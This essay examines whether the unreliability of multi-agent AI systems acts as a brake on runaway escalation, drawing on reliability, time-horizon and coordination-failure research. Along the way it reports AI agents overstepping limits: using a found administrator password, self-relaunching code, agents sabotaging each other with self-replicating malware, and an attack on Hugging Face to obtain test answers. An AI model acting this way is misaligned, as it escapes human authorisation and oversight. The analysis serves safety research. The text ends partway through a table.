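# Does the unreliability of multi-agent AI systems act as a brake on runaway escalation?

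## What the argument claims and how it could be wrong

A multi-agent AI system is a group of language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text) that act through software tools and pass work to one another. These systems often misread instructions, lose information between one model and the next, and work at cross-purposes. The argument is that this unreliability also limits the danger they pose, because a group of models that cannot dependably finish an ordinary office task probably cannot keep up a dangerous activity that feeds on itself and spreads. This argument can be read in several ways, and the evidence bears on each differently.

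### Agents, collectives and escalation

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of several AI systems that could share the work when a company hires someone. One in the personnel department processes the new employee, one in IT sets up computer access, and one in finance arranges the pay. Each is an *agent*, a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools and uses the results of earlier steps. The IT agent, for example, checks whether a user name is free, reads the result, creates the account and tests it.

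Together they form an *agent collective*, a group of agents that exchange messages, files or instructions, whether or not anyone designed them to. Agents that find a shared folder and start leaving each other notes there are also a collective, and the press often calls such a group a swarm. *Scaffolding* is the software, roles, checks and memory that engineers build around the models to make them work as a system. In the example, it includes the queue that passes the new employee from one department to the next and the permissions that keep the payroll agent out of medical files.

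Suppose the IT agent lacks the right to create an account. It could report this and wait. If it instead finds an administrator's password in a shared file and uses it, that is an *escalation*, meaning growth in the number of agents involved, in their access or in the reach of their actions, beyond what people authorised. An escalation can end there. It becomes a *runaway process* when each round of activity causes, on average, a larger one, as when ten unauthorised agents start twelve, which start about fourteen. If ten start only eight, which start about six, the process is dying out, even though new agents keep appearing for a while.

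It can take little to set off an escalation. Reid and colleagues describe a run of The AI Scientist, a system built in 2024 to write and run its own experiments. It wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes climbed until people intervened. This was an *external stop*, in which people or outside systems end an escalation. In an *internal stop*, the agents' own failures end it. A *brake* here is any failure by the agents that slows or ends an escalation.

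### The argument in steps

With these terms the reassuring thought becomes three premises and a conclusion:

1. An escalation continues only if agents carry out long chains of steps correctly.
2. It continues only if agents coordinate with one another.
3. Present agents are bad at both.
4. So an escalation among present agents dies out before it becomes dangerous.

The first premise fits some escalations well. Breaking into a guarded computer network means finding a weakness, exploiting it, obtaining passwords and moving on to the next machine. One mistake can leave the intruder stuck, and the odds of success fall as the chain of steps grows. But The AI Scientist needed only a piece of code that restarted it. A collective can also try more than one chain. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told CBS News (2026), in *What is an "AI swarm"*, that a swarm divides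 the work, leaves notes for the next agent and changes its approach when it is blocked. If one agent in a hundred gets through, the others may only have to copy it. So the premise is most plausible the first time any agent attempts the hardest step of an escalation, and much less plausible afterwards.

Some kinds of growth need little coordination, such as agents merely starting copies of themselves. Even when agents can divide the work, coordinating may help only a little. Will Anderson, research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, cites an Anthropic experiment in which a coordinated swarm found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents did when both processed the same amount of text. If that held generally, agents would lose little by failing to coordinate, and the second premise would be doubtful. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson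 (2026) doubts that it does, because separate agents can each scan their own section of code, whereas a real attack may depend on chaining together weaknesses that different agents have found and acting before the defenders respond.

The third premise is empirical, and measurements exist for single agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks requiring web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 customer-service cases in which the agent changes bookings or issues refunds. They ran every task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions and with deliberately broken tools. Over those 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains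 on the customer-service cases and almost none on the assistant tasks.

One part of the reliability score is outcome consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues compute for each task as (2q − 1)², where q is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that fails every time scores 1, the maximum. Low consistency therefore shows that agents often fail at tasks they can sometimes do, not that they are unable to do them. This matters for the brake because an agent that manages a difficult step one time in five is no use for payroll but may be good enough for a break-in that allows fifty attempts.

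The tests with broken tools support the same conclusion. Most models lost little accuracy when the researchers made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, so a technical fault is unlikely to halt an agent for long. Reworded instructions did more damage, though how much varied between models. That weakness could matter more in a collective than in a single agent, because agents can reword the task each time they hand it over, but Rabanser and colleagues did not test collectives. For the coordination half of the premise, Reid and colleagues list the failures to expect: agents misinterpret each other's messages, get stuck in conversational loops, make wrong assumptions about what other agents know, and confirm each other's errors instead of checking them.

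Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that agents stop when they fail. An agent that fails at a step may halt, but it may also try again, ask another agent for help, or do something nobody intended. An escalation dies out only if failures remove activity faster than the agents still working add to it, and the three premises don't address whether that happens.

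### Three versions of the conclusion

"Dies out before it becomes dangerous" runs together three claims that can come apart.

The boldest version, *stopping*, is that the agents' failures end an escalation without anyone intervening. If this is true, even an escalation that nobody notices is safe, because it will collapse. Records of real escalations are a fairly direct test, because they can show whether activity fell before people intervened or only after.

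In the *slowing* version of the argument, failures delay the escalation long enough for people to end it. This version depends on how quickly people respond as well as how quickly the agents escalate. A slow escalation that nobody is watching eventually gets as far as a fast one, so how much the delay helps depends on how well people monitor the agents.

In the *ceiling* version of the argument, failures limit how far an escalation can go. Agents may keep going for weeks and bother many people, but they can't carry out the seriously harmful steps. This version can be true even if the stopping version is false. How much protection the ceiling gives depends on how high it is, since agents may do a great deal of damage without reaching it, and on how quickly better models raise it.

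### Who holds something like it

No single author appears to have stated the whole argument for groups of agents, so it has to be pieced together from several sources. The closest version is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that people must lose control as a result. They write that companies will be constantly tempted to let AI systems do larger tasks from end to end, but that the safety risks of doing so will act as a "natural check". They expect this check to come mostly from market forces, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay from Second Thoughts, highlights a related passage that describes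 the "capability-reliability gap", the distance between what a system can do and what it does dependably, as a major barrier to useful agents.

Most of this reasoning depends on human decisions. Managers see that a system makes errors, so they do not give it important work, and it never gets the access it would need to start an escalation. This is real protection where it applies, but it is only preventive, so it does not show what happens once a collective is already active somewhere it should not be. One remark in the essay comes closer to addressing that. Narayanan and Kapoor consider agents that developers train by trial and error to maximise a single objective over a long period, a method known for producing systems that exploit loopholes. They expect such agents to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real settings. This is roughly the ceiling version of the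 argument, but it covers only one kind of training and concerns agents in general rather than groups.

They have since acknowledged some limits to their argument. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) separates their argument about slow economic adoption from their argument about misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. A collective already running inside an AI company would not have to wait either. A later essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), responds to the attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the attack, but that controlling more capable agents will take adequate investment in new methods. By their account, many AI safety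 researchers saw a crisis of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, while security practitioners saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. As they describe it, neither group counts on the agents' own mistakes for protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor also helped to write the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, which recommends that users demand more reliability from agents with more autonomy, because no human is there to catch those agents' errors before they take effect. So the people who have done most to document the unreliability of agents treat it mainly as a reason to restrain them. In particular, none of them clearly argues for the stopping version.

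### The opposing side

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the fullest catalogue of what can go wrong when AI systems interact. It distinguishes three failure modes. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, as when an IT agent and a payroll agent both have to set up a new employee and each waits for the other to go first. *Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, such as an IT agent that has to buy a laptop and a finance agent that has to keep spending down. *Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want, as when the pricing agents of two rival shops settle on high prices.

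Of these, only miscoordination straightforwardly works as a brake. Collusion is successful coordination, and conflict can either slow escalation or add to it. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which conflict added to it. The company put several Claude agents into a shared codebase with incompatible instructions about which programming language to convert it to. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some resorted to sabotage with self-replicating malware. Their failure to cooperate was itself an escalation, so evidence that multi-agent systems fail supports the brake argument only if we know which kind of failure occurred. Hammond and colleagues add that errors tolerable in a single agent may compound in a network, and that systems that adapt to one another can fall into dangerous feedback loops.

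Anderson draws four lessons from the incidents of 2026. A group of agents can have dangerous abilities that none of its members has, so tests of single agents will miss them. Misbehaviour can be correlated, because when one copy of a model goes wrong in some situation, other copies in that situation are likely to do the same. Rogue swarms will tend towards more ambitious goals. Finally, training that fixes one of Hammond and colleagues' failure modes may worsen another, since agents that learn to work well together also learn what they need to collude.

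In his third lesson, the most relevant to the brake, Anderson argues that any process that removes some swarms and spares others will favour the persistent ones. If he is right, the same should hold when the agents' own failures remove the swarms. A brake that stopped nine escalations in ten would then leave the one that was hardest to stop. But he calls the evidence mixed, and notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack kept to the modest goal of getting the answers to their own test.

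AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on broader grounds. It disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. The claim that present agents are unreliable is not one of the six. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the July attack, holds a view far from theirs. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) quotes her as writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

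Three objections apply to every version of the argument. Failures can themselves cause harm, as when an agent deletes a database instead of stopping. Better scaffolding can catch and repair failures that would have ended an escalation. Reliability can also improve abruptly, so a brake that works for one generation of models may not work for the next.

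## How errors add up over a long chain of steps

If an escalation needs a long chain of correct steps, an agent that usually gets each step right can still be unlikely to complete it. Let p be the *per-step success rate*, the probability that an agent gets one step right. If success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another, the agent gets two steps right with probability p × p, and n steps right with probability pⁿ. An agent with p = 0.9 looks competent at any single step, but 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005, so it completes a 50-step chain roughly once in 200 attempts. This fall in the chance of overall success as the chain gets longer is called *error compounding*.

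The same rule gives the longest chain an agent can manage at a chosen success level s. If pⁿ = s, then n = ln(s)/ln(p). At p = 0.9, the agent has an even chance of completing about 6.6 steps and an 80% chance of completing only 2.1. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and stress that the chain also lengthens as the agent becomes more reliable at each step. At p = 0.99, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps.

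The rule also applies to handoffs between agents. *The Hidden Cost of Agentic Failure*, from the technology publisher O'Reilly, warns that a system whose agents each succeed 98% of the time can drop to an overall success rate of 90% or lower. Five agents in a row bring it to about 90%.

### A half-life for agents

It is easy to time a person fixing a software bug, even though nobody can count the steps involved. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, compares agents with skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing tasks that take a professional two hours. The agent's own working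 time can differ, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple link between task length and failure. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of failing, which statisticians call the *hazard*, in each minute a task would take a human. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would then complete two-hour tasks a quarter of the time and four-hour tasks one time in sixteen, so its horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. This is the rule pⁿ with minutes in place of steps. It fit METR's early data well, which Ord took as a hint that long tasks fail more often because they contain many subtasks, failing any one of them fails the whole task, and agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

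If that were right, it would support the idea that unreliability acts as a brake, because an escalation ten times as long as an agent's half-life would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

The half-life model predicts that an agent's 50% horizon is about 3.1 times its 80% horizon, whatever the agent's ability. The two horizons are ln(0.5)/ln(p) and ln(0.8)/ln(p), so ln(p) cancels when we divide the first by the second. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes. Ord considered that ratio, about 4, close enough to the prediction given the noise.

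### Why the gap grew to eleven

Later models fit much worse. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of almost 11. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon is wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, but the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, has a similar gap. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, puts its 50% horizon at 12 hours, and the paper's figures imply an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

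Part of this gap comes from the curve METR fits, which sets the chance of success on a task of length t at 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. This curve puts the chance of failure on very short tasks near zero. Agents do occasionally fail such tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower, raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, so the ratio between the two horizons dropped to about 4.

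Two other problems bias the results in the same direction. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's fitting procedure made every curve slightly too shallow, and the figures for Opus 4.5 above predate the correction. The human times are also rough, because a researcher estimates them when no professional has completed the task. METR calculates that only 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four of the true value. These errors tend to lower 80% horizons, and to raise 50% horizons for the most capable models.

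So some of the elevenfold gap is an artefact. But there are also two substantive explanations, and they have different consequences for the brake.

One is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Imagine an agent with a half-life of 20 hours on the easy half of tasks and 30 minutes on the hard half, with a constant hazard on each task. The agent completes most of the hard tasks that take ten minutes but almost none of those that take four hours. It still completes 87% of the easy four-hour tasks, so its overall success rate levels off just below half. Its 50% horizon is about 118 minutes and its 80% horizon about 21 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. Ord anticipated this effect in a footnote.

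METR's tests of GPT-5 provide direct evidence that tasks differ in this way. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR reports that the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were a coin toss, an agent would succeed in all of six runs on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

The other explanation is that the hazard falls as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that has got through the difficult opening has understood the problem, or because it repairs its mistakes. Hamilton (2026), in the blog post *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which extends the half-life model with a parameter k. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. He found values below 1 for every model, between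 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. This result persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Opus 4.5 still puzzled him, because its wide gap had led him to expect a k close to the human value, but the estimate was similar to those for other agents.

The choice of curve greatly affects the predicted success rate on long tasks. The table extends each curve to a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon.

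| Curve | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | Success at ten times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.1 | 0.1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 6.6 | 6% |
| METR's curve, with β set to match Opus 4.5's gap | 10.7 | 21% |

The last column is extrapolation, because none of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours and ten times Opus 4.5's horizon is 48 hours. Where data are plentiful, the curves are hard to tell apart, and Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for seven others. The argument that agents will almost certainly fail at anything far beyond their horizon relies on the curve in the table that fits the newest models worst.

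### Does the hazard really fall?

Hamilton's result has a weakness that more data of the same kind can't fix. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, produces the same flattened curve as a hazard that falls within each task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any curve of METR's type with β at or below 1 (a gap of 4 or more) could have come from such a mixture, or even from tasks on which the hazard rises.

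Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task to separate these cases. If the hazard is constant on each task, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a two-hour task of the same kind once. The task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in both of two runs should then be half the ordinary 50% horizon. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, a fresh hour is riskier than a second hour, and the two-run horizon should be less than half. If the hazard rises, it should be more than half.

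For the frontier models, Zhao's median estimates correspond to about 70% of the ordinary horizon in METR's newer data and 76% in the older data, which points to a rising hazard. No model's 95% interval was entirely within the range for a falling hazard. In the older data, the intervals from runs started at different times excluded a constant or falling hazard for all five frontier models. The newer data are less clear. Three of the five frontier models that allowed this comparison gave the same result, but none of ten models did when Zhao kept only tasks that professionals had completed while being timed.

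This evidence depends on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm, including that runs of a task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Tasks that take people longer may also be harder for agents by more than the extra time suggests, which could explain the results even if agents don't become more error-prone as they work. Zhao points out that telling these explanations apart would take experiments that cut the same task to several lengths. For now, there is a lot of support for the claim that tasks differ greatly, but little for the claim that agents become less likely to fail the longer they go without failing.

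The case for a brake is therefore mixed. An agent's horizon averages over tasks it almost always completes and tasks it almost never does, so we can't tell from it which kind a given break-in would be. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work and, as Ord notes, involve no interaction with other agents.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

One possible cause of a rising hazard is that a model's own mistakes, still visible in the record it works from, make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. To test for it, they designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so that little else could cause errors. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

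The researchers tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of having made no errors. A model with a constant per-step success rate of 0.99 would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

Accuracy fell as the task went on, which could have been caused by the growing length of the text or by the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at that turn. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even in larger models. The product rule was therefore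 too optimistic for these models, because p dropped after each mistake.

But this mechanism may already be outdated. When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete longer chains. In a separate test, the researchers measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could do no more than six. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the product rule, GPT-5's result implies roughly one error in 10,000 steps.

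Self-conditioning may still affect agents' work. The reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they presumably recalculated the total from the words. An agent partway through a computer network can't do that and has to rely on its earlier notes about which passwords work and which machines it has reached. If those notes are wrong, reasoning carefully from them won't help much. Other agents in a collective may rely on the same notes.

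*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents' failures, also finds that long histories make agents less reliable on more realistic tasks. In one set of tests, web-browsing agents that succeeded 40–50% of the time on short versions of a task fell below 10% when the same task came at the end of a longer history. They mostly lost track of the objective and repeated unproductive actions, even though the information they needed was still in the text available to them. An agent in such a loop keeps running without making progress, which is close to the kind of failure the brake argument depends on.

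*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, studies a related change in how agents fail. It splits a model's error into *bias*, which repeats across runs, as when the model picks the same wrong answer every time, and *variance*, which changes from run to run, as when it picks a different wrong answer each time. Total error is bias squared plus variance. *Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance, and it ranges from 0 (all errors are consistent) to 1 (all are inconsistent).

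Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general-knowledge questions, safety questions and software repairs, in most cases with at least 30 samples per question. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions also require longer reasoning, they tested the effect of length by comparing samples of the same question that were above and below the median length. The longer samples were substantially more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

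A model can therefore become more incoherent while making fewer mistakes, if a larger share of those mistakes are random. The paper suggests, but does not test, that this pattern arises because small random deviations accumulate over a long run unless something corrects them.

This supports the brake argument in one respect, because a group of agents whose errors are random is unlikely to pursue an unauthorised goal for long. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong aim. But trying again is also more likely to fix random errors than consistent ones. The tasks they studied all had a clear right answer, and the researchers worry that consistent errors would dominate in a model trained on a badly specified objective.

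### What a real escalation would change

The product rule assumes that the steps are independent and share the same probability p, that a single error makes the whole chain fail, and that the agent never tries again. A real escalation would probably violate all three assumptions, mostly in ways that make unreliability a weaker brake.

The rule assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. Self-conditioning makes long chains less likely to succeed than the rule predicts, but differences between tasks make them more likely to succeed. Suppose an agent's per-step success rate is 0.99 on half of all computer networks and 0.81 on the other half, for an average of 0.9. The agent completes a 50-step chain 60% of the time on the first half and almost never on the second. Overall it succeeds about 30% of the time, whereas applying the average rate to every step gives 0.5%.

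Retries matter even more. If an agent can attempt each step twice, and the attempts are independent, the per-step success rate rises from 90% to 99% and the 50-step chain succeeds 60% of the time. With three attempts per step, it succeeds 95% of the time. Agents seem to get past many faults in practice, since Rabanser and colleagues found that random tool failures reduced most models' accuracy only slightly. These results are for a single agent on a single chain, but many copies could each start a chain.

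The strength of the brake depends on how many errors are irreversible. A wrong password usually delays the agent by a few seconds, whereas deleting the only account it controls ends the attempt. Suppose each try at a step succeeds 90% of the time, fails harmlessly 9% of the time and does something irreversible 1% of the time. An agent that tries again after every harmless failure then has a 58% chance of completing 50 steps. Hägele and colleagues point out that actions in the real world are often irreversible, which strengthens the brake. But some irreversible errors stop an agent only if people respond to them. An agent that sets off an alarm, for example, can carry on if nobody checks it.

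Retrying also doesn't help with a step the agent can never do, and the third of tasks that GPT-5 failed every time suggests that many such steps exist near the edge of an agent's ability. An escalation that requires one of them will stop there however many times the agent tries. This supports the ceiling version of the argument but has little to do with compounding, because the agent would fail at that step even in a one-step chain.

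## How groups of agents fail to coordinate

An agent that works well alone can still fail in a group, because its results also depend on what the other agents tell it and what they expect it to do. The brake argument is that such failures keep agents from coordinating well enough to sustain an escalation.

### One task, three agents

The new employee from the earlier example starts on 2 November, works three days a week and earns three fifths of a £50,000 salary. The personnel agent holds her contract and leads the task. The IT agent can create accounts and the payroll agent can set up pay, but neither can open the contract.

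The personnel agent sends the other two a summary with her name, her start date and a salary of £50,000. It leaves out that she will work three days a week. The payroll agent assumes she will earn £50,000, while the personnel agent meant the full-time rate, and neither asks the other. Their roles are also unclear. Nobody has said which agent should open the staff record, so the IT agent and the payroll agent each open one, under different employee numbers.

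The payroll agent then reports monthly pay of £4,167. The personnel agent could work out from the contract that the right figure is £2,500, but it accepts the payroll agent's figure. Meanwhile, the IT and payroll agents are deadlocked. The IT agent won't activate the account until payroll confirms the employee number, and the payroll agent won't confirm the number until it has a work email address, which requires an active account. The personnel agent has had a reply from both, so it marks the task complete without opening either record.

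Only the deadlock stopped any work here. The other failures made the result wrong but left the agents running, so the company will pay the salary on time but in the wrong amount. A high failure rate on tasks like this one therefore doesn't measure how often a group stops working, which is the rate that matters for the version of the argument in which failures stop the agents.

### Which failures are common

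The best-known count of these failures is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). With the help of expert annotators, they identified 14 failure modes in three categories. They report how often each mode occurs in 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks, which are software kits for building multi-agent systems.

| Category | Share of failures | What it includes | In the example |
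|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Departing from the task or role, repeating finished steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop | Two agents open a staff record |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32% | Not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent, restarting the conversation, acting against one's own reasoning | Nobody asks whether £50,000 is the full-time rate |
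| Task verification | 24% | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly | The lead agent opens neither record |

A single agent can also produce many of these failures. The most common mode, at about 16%, is repeating a completed step. Agents whose actions contradict their own reasoning account for about 13 of the 32 percentage points for misalignment. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together make up less than 3%.

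The percentages are shares of all the failures in the records, so they don't show how often runs fail or which mistake was decisive. They also change with the sample. An earlier version of the study, with a little over 200 records, put the shares at 42%, 37% and 21%, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes those figures. A larger drawback is that the study used older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CodeLlama, which much stronger ones have since replaced. The list of failure types is therefore more useful today than the frequencies.

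The best evidence for current models is *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026), which studied more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation inside its own sealed computing environment, and could reach the others only by message. The 488 scenarios ranged from legal work, where all the agents had the same goal, to price negotiations, where their goals differed. No agent had everything it needed to finish alone.

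Many lead agents contacted nobody, even though they had a directory of the other agents and their abilities. Whether they used it depended mostly on whether their instructions named a document that another agent held. In an antitrust case, the lead agent wrote that an expert's report and a data file had not been provided, although agents it had never contacted held both. When lead agents did send questions, they often filed their work before the replies arrived, and did so more often in larger teams. In some teams, agents kept asking each other questions in a loop and never submitted anything.

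These are failures of current models on realistic work, so the claim that agents coordinate badly does not apply only to models from 2024. But the agents worked in separate environments for separate employers. Copies of one model that share a folder would need to learn less about each other.

### Nobody checks

No agent in the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes redid a calculation, but they accepted each other's claims about what a document contained or what a system allowed. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. When an agent makes a false report like this, the rest of the group tends to accept it and stop trying.

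Agents' trust in each other's reports would act as a brake on escalation, because one mistaken report that a route is closed can end an attempt that would have worked. But the same trust speeds up a group whose information is right. If one agent reports a working password, the others can use it at once without checking it.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' list of failures to newer models and found that poor checking separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure. Gemini 3 Flash accepted wrong output as correct in 66% of its failed runs and 14% of its successful ones, and Kimi K2 did so in 83% and 43%. However, the labels describe a controlling agent's behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about how agents check their peers.

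Discussion among agents is not always a substitute for checking, because a group can compare answers and still fail to correct a mistake. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined debates on questions in medicine, finance, ethics and other fields, and on short coding tasks. In each debate, agents answered, read each other's answers and revised their own over several rounds. The study labelled the errors in 3,211 failed debates. The group failed to recover from a mistake in 95% of them, and went wrong in reaching agreement in 83%.

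Those percentages are hard to interpret alone, because 91% of a sample of 500 successful debates also contained errors. The failed debates differed in that their mistakes went uncorrected. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but agents agreed before anyone had tested the answer in 71% of the failed debates and only 20% of the successful ones. A misreading of the question persisted throughout in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones.

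Majorities strongly influenced the outcome. When most agents began with a wrong answer, the group reached the right one in only about a third of cases. Correct minorities gave way to the group in 13.5% of all debates and won it over in 5.8%. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents abandoned a correct minority view after other agents criticized it. In another case, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

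In tests by Pitre and colleagues, increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 75% to 36% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Teams built from a single model more often failed to recover than mixed teams did. A likely reason is *correlated errors*, which several agents make together and so cannot correct in one another.

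Most of the debating agents were small open models, and debates leave out most of what agents do with files and tools. The result about evidence probably carries over better than the failure rates, because an agent that tries a password, for example, learns immediately whether it works, whatever the majority thinks.

### How much coordination costs

It is hard to tell from a failed run whether the agents coordinated badly or the task was too difficult for them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, separated the two with 32 puzzles that a single model can usually solve, such as finding a route through a grid. In one condition, a model saw the whole puzzle and had one chance to revise its answer. In the other, two copies of the model each saw part of the puzzle and had to exchange messages to solve it. The *collaboration tax* is the difference between the average scores,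 on a scale from 0 to 1:

tax = score of one agent with all the information − score of two agents with the information split between them

The weakest of the 11 models lost about half of their solo score, and the loss shrank steadily as models became more capable. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.35, while two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.93, so splitting the information can't have lowered GPT-5's score by more than 0.07. When GPT-5 worked with GPT-4.1 nano, the pair scored 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which went first. Both scores are well below 0.93 but above 0.64, the midpoint of the two averages, so the stronger model partly made up for the weaker one.

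Sun and colleagues traced the loss to four habits. Agents stated facts that neither partner had seen, didn't ask their partner for missing facts, answered before combining the two halves, and accepted their partner's answer without working it out again. Telling the agents to avoid all four habits recovered 38% of the loss, with a margin of error of 14 points. A few lines of instructions would not have helped that much if the agents had lacked the ability to solve the puzzles.

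GPT-5, a model from 2025, coordinated almost perfectly, while newer and stronger models often failed to contact each other. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Sun and colleagues told both agents that the puzzle was split between them, whereas the agents in the other study often had to notice for themselves that another agent had what they lacked. Current models seem fairly good at coordinating once they know they have to, but much worse at realising when they have to. The puzzles were simple and involved only two agents, so coordination losses could be larger in bigger groups.

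### When a group beats a single agent

A group can still be worth its coordination costs if the work divides well. To find out when it is, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared groups with single agents on the same computing budget. The revised version of their study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and one of five architectures:

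- a single agent
- *independent* agents, whose outputs a program joins together without comparing them
- a *centralised* group, in which a lead agent hands out the work and checks it
- a *decentralised* group, in which the agents debate as equals
- a *hybrid* group, with a lead agent and some direct messages between the others

The results depended far more on the task than on the architecture. Changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate, so +80.8% for financial analysis means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

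| Task | Single agent's success | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |
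| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |

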